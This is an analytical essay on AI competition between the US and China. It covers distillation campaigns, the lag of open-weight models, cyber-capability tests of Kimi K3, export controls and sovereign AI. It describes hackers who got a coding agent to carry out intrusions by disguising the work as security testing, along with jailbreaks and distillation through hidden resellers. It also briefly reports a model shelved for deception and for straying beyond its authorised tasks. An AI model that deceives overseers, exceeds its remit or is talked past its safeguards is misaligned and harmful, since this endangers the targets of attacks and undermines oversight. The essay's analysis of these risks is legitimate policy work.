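In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the companies had collected billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

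American developers do not allow access from China, so the companies allegedly worked through resellers who concealed them, much as Soviet buyers had used front companies. The agencies advised developers to watch for unusual accounts and share what they learn with each other. They also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which is the same idea as Gus Weiss's scheme to supply the Soviet Union with faulty technology. Altering answers has a similar drawback to his scheme, because a developer that suspects the wrong customer will give worse answers to an innocent one.

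The Chinese government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report of November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to the scale of the copying and to how the companies got access.

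### How much Chinese progress comes from distillation

The three agencies call distillation "the critical core" of how these companies develop their models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, also thinks many people in Washington exaggerate the importance of distillation. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and points out that Moonshot developed its own way of making many AI agents work together. He still wants to punish companies that get access by fraud, but he expects stopping them would slow Chinese progress without ending it. He considers a ban on distillation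 itself unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

The agencies give stronger evidence that large-scale distillation took place than that it was decisive. They infer its importance from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, and don't estimate how good the Chinese models would have been without it. Some of their details are also inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But according to a database kept by Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. R1 came out in January 2025, so these two models could have contributed only to later versions.

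A better test would resemble the study of East German spying, which compared industries by how much spies had stolen from them. If distillation were the main cause, Chinese models should have improved most in the skills their developers copied most heavily. The agencies have lists of such skills, but they have not published how much of each was copied. On the present evidence, distillation has probably saved Chinese companies a good deal of time and money, but they still needed chips, capable engineers and methods of their own.

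### How far behind the open models are

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is a rough measure of how long closed developers can keep a capability to themselves. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips has its capabilities. Chinese companies produce most of the strongest open-weight models.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year, on an index that combines many tests. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months. The gap seems to be longer in hacking. Epoch AI's summary page, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published earlier by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months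 for models released during most of 2025.

*How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of test questions and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may train their models on the questions in public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Estimates that rely on public tests may understate the gap.

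All these figures also start from a closed model's release. Its developer may have been using it internally for weeks or months before that, and outsiders cannot measure this part of the lead. A lead of a few months is a larger gap in capability when progress is fast. A four-month lead corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

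A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.AI, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users received the fixes. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

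### Testing Kimi K3

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after the model's release. Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed.

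The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The model gets a flaw, tries to develop it into an attack, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's computer. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

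The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

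The two institutes called the results preliminary. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than the comparison suggests. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the results show that a lead can be small on average but large on the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 earned a third of the marks on ExploitBench but never completed the most important kind of attack.

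The Decoder, a news site, suggested that distillation may explain this weakness. Closed models usually refuse to write such attacks for ordinary customers, so a model trained on their outputs would have few examples to copy. If that is right, safeguards against misuse also protect a developer's lead. However, these tasks may simply be harder, and a weaker model would then fail them however its developers had trained it.

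### Chips and plutonium

People who want to control AI often compare chips to fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs need. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose controlling chips because they are a physical input that developers need. One of them, "Chips for Peace", borrows from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Participating countries would regulate their own frontier models, share the benefits of AI widely and keep essential inputs from countries that stayed out.

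Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that AI and nuclear weapons both depend on limited physical inputs, but they think the important similarities end there. A country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade material, so inspectors can check whether it has started to make any. Harmless AI models can't be separated from dangerous ones in this way, since a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Governments built the first bombs, whereas private companies build most leading AI models. Other countries can often detect reactors or centrifuges crossing a border, but a finished model can cross unseen. Klyman and Piliero would rather have governments agree on how to use AI and require companies to assess the risks of their models.

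A few kilograms of missing plutonium could be enough for a bomb, so inspectors have to account for nearly all of it, but a few hundred missing chips hardly matter to a country that has the equivalent of two million H100s. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival down even if many chips get through. But the controls have to keep working, because better chips come out every few years, while plutonium stays useful for decades. A developer can also rent chips in another country, whereas a bomb-maker needs the plutonium itself.

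Hatz also reports the objection that a club of advanced countries controlling the supply could deepen inequality between nations, as critics say the nuclear treaty does.

### Weights and ciphers, methods and crafts

Weights have more in common with the encryption programs of the 1990s. Both are files that anyone can copy easily, without scarce materials, and that nobody can recall. But a good programmer could write a cipher alone, as Daniel Bernstein did, while training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, and running one takes many more than a home computer has. Withholding weights can therefore work for longer than withholding a cipher. A good cipher stays secure after publication and becomes more trustworthy as outsiders check it. Outsiders can study published weights too, but they can also remove the safeguards, a risk AISI considers irreversible.

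In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein objected to comparing model weights with ciphers. American courts protected the source code of ciphers because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a list of billions of weights, so Rozenshtein argued that publishing them is not usually speech in the same sense. If courts agree, a future government could restrict the publication of weights more easily than past governments could restrict that of ciphers.

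The methods of AI developers resemble the skills that British mechanics took abroad. Engineers learn many of them by practice, and companies try to protect them by paying engineers well and restricting access. The resemblance is weaker when a method is a computer program, because a thief can run a copy without understanding it. Some valuable methods are also simple enough to explain in a conversation, unlike the skill of setting up a spinning mule.

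Distillation has no close precedent. The nearest is reverse engineering, as when Soviet engineers took apart the Rolls-Royce Nene. But an engine cannot answer questions about how to cast its turbine blades, while a distiller can ask a model millions of questions and train another model on the answers. The Chinese steel plants did far better with teachers than with machines alone, and a model that customers can question is partly a teacher. Its answers can pass on its abilities, but usually not the methods its developers used to build it.

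Hatz defends the nuclear comparison against its critics by arguing that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives people words for strategic problems, shows them which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This is a good reason to study the history, but a government that wants to copy a particular control still has to show that AI resembles the earlier technology in the respects that made that control work.

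## Who may use the strongest AI models

A developer that has secured its weights still has to decide who may use the model. For several years the leading American companies sold access to almost anyone outside China and a few other countries. In 2026 developers and governments became more selective, and in June the US government briefly barred foreigners anywhere in the world from using two of Anthropic's models.

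### Why developers hold models back

OpenAI set an early example in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full version to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, found no strong evidence of misuse, and published the full version in November. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had posted their own copy, made with about $50,000 of computing time. The delay gave researchers some time to work on detecting machine-written text, but critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention.

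Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger in 2026. It reported that a preview of its Mythos model, working on its own, had found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. The company released Mythos only to selected partners because of its hacking ability, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. The partners could use it to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of this class that ordinary customers could use, with safeguards meant to block hacking.

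OpenAI had a different reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in tests of alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Choosing customers carefully would have helped much less than with Mythos, because the main worry was the model's own behaviour rather than what a customer might do with it. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

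Companies talk less about their commercial reasons for restricting access. One is that it protects a developer's lead by making distillation harder. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that Anthropic stopped customers from editing the record of a conversation in October 2026. Such editing had made it easier to extract the model's reasoning. Arrow's point that the owner of a secret may do best to use it alone also applies to a model that is good at AI research. A company that keeps such a model for its own staff can build the next one sooner, while its competitors use older ones. Existing AI laws do not cover what a developer does with a model inside the company, according to an expert comment that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

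Outsiders can sometimes guess why a company is restricting a model by looking at who gets access. A company worried about hacking should give access first to people who repair software, while one that distrusts the model itself should keep it from nearly everyone. But Anthropic's partners included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which maintain much of the world's software and are also very large customers or competitors, so favouring them made sense for both safety and profit.

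### Access through a company's servers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can let others use it without publishing the model. The developer can then turn away particular customers, block certain requests and keep records.

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its coding agent, a model that programs by itself, to attack about 30 organisations. The company believed that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers, who had disguised the work as defensive security tests to get the model to do it. The model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Hosting the model did not prevent the attack, but it let Anthropic see the activity and shut down the accounts. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer could not have monitored them. CNAS (2024) pointed out this general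 drawback of open models.

A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden help, from narrow ones, which yield a little help in particular circumstances. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks. It tries to make universal ones very hard to find, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate anyone who succeeds. Customers therefore lose some privacy, and many complained that the safeguards blocked too much.

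Hosting a model does little to prevent distillation, and it leaves the customer without a copy of the model. A business that relies on a hosted model depends on the developer and on any government that can give the developer orders.

### Three tiers of countries

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to American chips. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could get almost none. All other countries, including friendly ones like Poland and Switzerland, faced caps on the computing power they could import.

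The framework also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An H100 chip might perform 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so 100,000 chips would take about a month to reach the threshold. The rule did not cover published weights, which anyone could already download.

Allies in the middle tier objected. In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the official explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". No general scheme replaced the framework, but the Commerce Department could still tell a single company by private letter that it needed a licence, as it had often done with chipmakers.

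### The order of June 12

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed agencies to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before its release, according to Compliance Week. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later.

At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Some businesses lost access in the middle of a task. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

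The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a legal briefing, another American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method, as far as it knew, amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, this had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

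Tech Policy Press reports that at least one security researcher who had seen the work thought it was defensive research, not a jailbreak. It also mentions a single source's claim that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Others suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The government did not publish its evidence at the time, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the order.

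On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, which Anthropic could then supply to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model most customers used, remained unavailable. The same day another developer released its newest models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and told the government who those partners were.

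Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, with new filters that blocked more security work and temporarily sent some ordinary programming tasks to an older model. It was unclear which changes had persuaded the government, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic also planned to let officials test future models before release.

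### Whether using a model counts as an export

Mayer Brown reports that the letter cited two legal grounds. One was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia.

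Both grounds for the order can be challenged. The department's own advisory opinions, which had also left rented chips uncontrolled, did not treat using software over the internet as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The military intelligence rule applies to named countries, but the order applied to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order soon afterwards, so the episode did little to settle the law.

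The government's position has some basis, since American arms rules already cover the training of foreigners, and a model that teaches a foreigner to write a cyberattack does something similar. But the department did not rely on those rules. CFR, an American foreign policy institute, concluded that without a comprehensive federal law on AI, the government had to improvise with export controls. Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

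### GPS and its substitutes

President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare their position to that of countries that relied on GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and could still deny the signal in a crisis after that. Europe, China and Russia have together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, Galileo, BeiDou and GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial alone drove allies as well as rivals to build alternatives.

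Two of these systems are weak evidence for the claim. The Soviet Union began GLONASS for its own forces in the 1970s, when GPS was itself new, and China was unlikely to guide its missiles by an American signal, however reliable. Galileo is a better test because most of the countries that paid for it were American allies. European governments wanted a system that Washington could not switch off, and they approved Galileo two years after the United States had stopped degrading the GPS signal. They also wanted contracts for European companies and a share of the market in navigation equipment. Taxpayers financed the system after private investors declined to.

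Galileo began basic service in 2016, about 17 years after the European Commission proposed it. Most countries built no satellite navigation system of their own, and their citizens now use receivers that pick up several systems at once. So fear of being cut off can lead countries to build a substitute, but mainly rich countries that have other reasons to want one and can wait a long time.

AI is harder to duplicate than GPS in one way. A rival navigation system only has to be about as good as GPS, which improves slowly, but the cost of training a frontier AI model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a country that matched today's spending would have to spend about 12 times as much in two years to keep up. However, better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability roughly every eight months, so after two years a developer needs only about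 an eighth as much. A determined country can therefore afford to build a model as good as an old one, but it will struggle to match the newest.

Governments were trying to reduce their dependence on foreign AI even before the June order. A CNAS index published in April 2026 tracks 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's co-authors, reports that 50 of the projects are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both. About 70 percent of all the projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one, so many of them replace one kind of dependence with another.

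These figures are too early to show the effect of the June order. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe and its alliance with the United States, writes that European and Asian customers are now looking to less erratic suppliers. That is plausible, but it is unclear how many have switched. For most of them, the obvious substitute is an open-weight model, often a Chinese one, that someone else has paid to train.

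### Why anyone publishes weights

Companies that publish their best weights have usually been behind the leaders. A trailing company cannot charge much for access, so it gives up little by publishing. In return it gains users, free improvements from outside programmers, and a better chance of hiring good engineers. Publishing also forces the leaders to cut their prices. The holder's net loss, N in the earlier rough calculation, is small for such a company because most of the damage falls on its rivals.

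Other companies sell what people need to run a model. Nvidia sells chips, and free models increase demand for them. In July 2026 it joined Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others in a public statement, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories stressed that customers can adapt an open model, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also conceded that a developer loses control of its weights once it releases them.

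The signatories were responding to reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful model and use it for conquest or repression. Banning American companies from using published models would not prevent this, since the government could keep its model secret.

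China's government has political reasons to favour open models, since foreign companies that build on them depend less on the United States. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi's next theme was security and control, and judged that China had not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

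### The autumn proposals

On October 16, China's government published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would restrict or ban, 23 of them in AI. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that exporters could face restrictions on models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters. The draft would ban the export of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

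The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Chinese government would thus let foreigners use a model on Chinese servers, where it could later cut off their access, but might stop them from running their own copy abroad. The size limit looks easy to avoid, because a developer could train a model with just under 2 trillion parameters and smaller models keep getting better. The separate test of ability might still cover some of these models.

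The Chinese government has not ruled out open releases. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22 an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, took the draft as a sign that China could stop the flow of open models if it wished. CNAS also saw a potential shift in Chinese policy.

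According to Zhou, the United States had not blacklisted the Chinese developers of open-weight models by mid-October. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the US government's voluntary review of new models exempts open-weight models made by American companies. The exemption is odd if the review is meant to catch dangerous models, because mistakes are hardest to correct once a model's weights are published.

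Two articles in the legal publication Lawfare discuss what the government could still do. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if applied at the right points. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. These protections would avoid the main fault American judges found in the old rules on ciphers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how open each release should be by assessing its risks, with several levels between fully closed and fully open.

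### Denial or stronger defences

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI will soon resemble nuclear, chemical and biological technology in its power to cause mass destruction. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, they propose that governments track advanced chips, developers guard their model weights, and AI companies screen for misuse as DNA-printing laboratories do. They expect deterrence, rather than these measures, to restrain the great powers, each of which would threaten to sabotage any rival project that aims at dominance.

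The worry about terrorists depends on how many people have access to a model. If one person in a million would use it to attack a city's water supply, and 50 million people can use it without restriction, there are 50 potential attackers.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against restricting access to the strongest AI models. They think restriction requires nearly every capable developer in every country to cooperate, which becomes less likely as training gets cheaper. They also think it concentrates AI in a few companies, leaving everyone else unprepared if even one model leaks. They would rather strengthen the defences that an attacker with such a model would still have to get through. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but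 an email filter can examine the sender and the links.

Supporters of denial can answer that some defences take too long. People can update a browser within days, but replacing a water company's old computers takes years, and an engineered virus could spread widely before anyone had a vaccine. Supporters of diffusion can reply that defenders need practice with strong models to find these weaknesses. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and Big Sleep found it in time for SQLite's maintainers to fix it. But poorly funded organisations with old software often cannot use such tools, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, so wide access may still leave them unprotected.

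Much of the disagreement is about time. Open models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by about half a year, so withholding a closed model gives defenders roughly that long to make repairs. That helps if the repairs take three months, but not much if they take five years. Restricted release followed by wider access, as with Mythos and Fable 5, therefore suits software flaws better than biology, where a longer refusal may be justified. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single control, and recommends combining limits on computing power with limits on access to running models.

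### Offers to share

Governments also offer AI to other countries to win influence. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications, partly to keep buyers from choosing Chinese ones. Among buyers, the United Arab Emirates has gone furthest, accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for an American framework for a very large data-centre campus. It has developed its own open-weight models, called Falcon, but still depends on American chips.

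Chan reports that the United States and China have made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The system would share information about dangers rather than capabilities, which makes it similar to Washington's earlier sharing of information with Moscow about locks for nuclear weapons.

Poorer countries have less to offer in exchange. They mostly ask for computing power, training, and models that work in their own languages. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China with more than 140 co-sponsors, that called for helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Like Article 66.2 of the TRIPS agreement, it does not oblige anyone to transfer anything. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a voluntary global fund of $3 billion, about 1 percent of private American investment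 in AI in 2025. At a meeting in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed their own $60 billion fund, which would draw on public, private and charitable money.

Other proposals would have the developers pay. In 2020, researchers at Oxford suggested a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. Companies may agree to this more readily than to handing over technology, because the promise costs little while such profits seem remote. But as with a recipient's promise to behave, the company would have to keep its word after becoming much more powerful.

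So far, poorer countries have mostly gained access to AI and much less of the skill needed to build it. People there can use hosted models, often for free, and programmers can download open ones. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open model to a national language costs a few million dollars at most. India's government supports the Sarvam models, which are trained on Indian languages, for use in health and education. Kenya is using its geothermal power to attract foreign partners for a data-centre campus.

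These projects can teach local engineers to adapt and run models, which is more than the machinery-only steel plants in China received. They teach much less about training a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without such models to keep legally obtained copies of open weights, and the computers and staff to run them, in case a foreign government cuts off access. They estimate that the computers would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of the poorest countries cannot spend that much, so several of them may have to share one centre.
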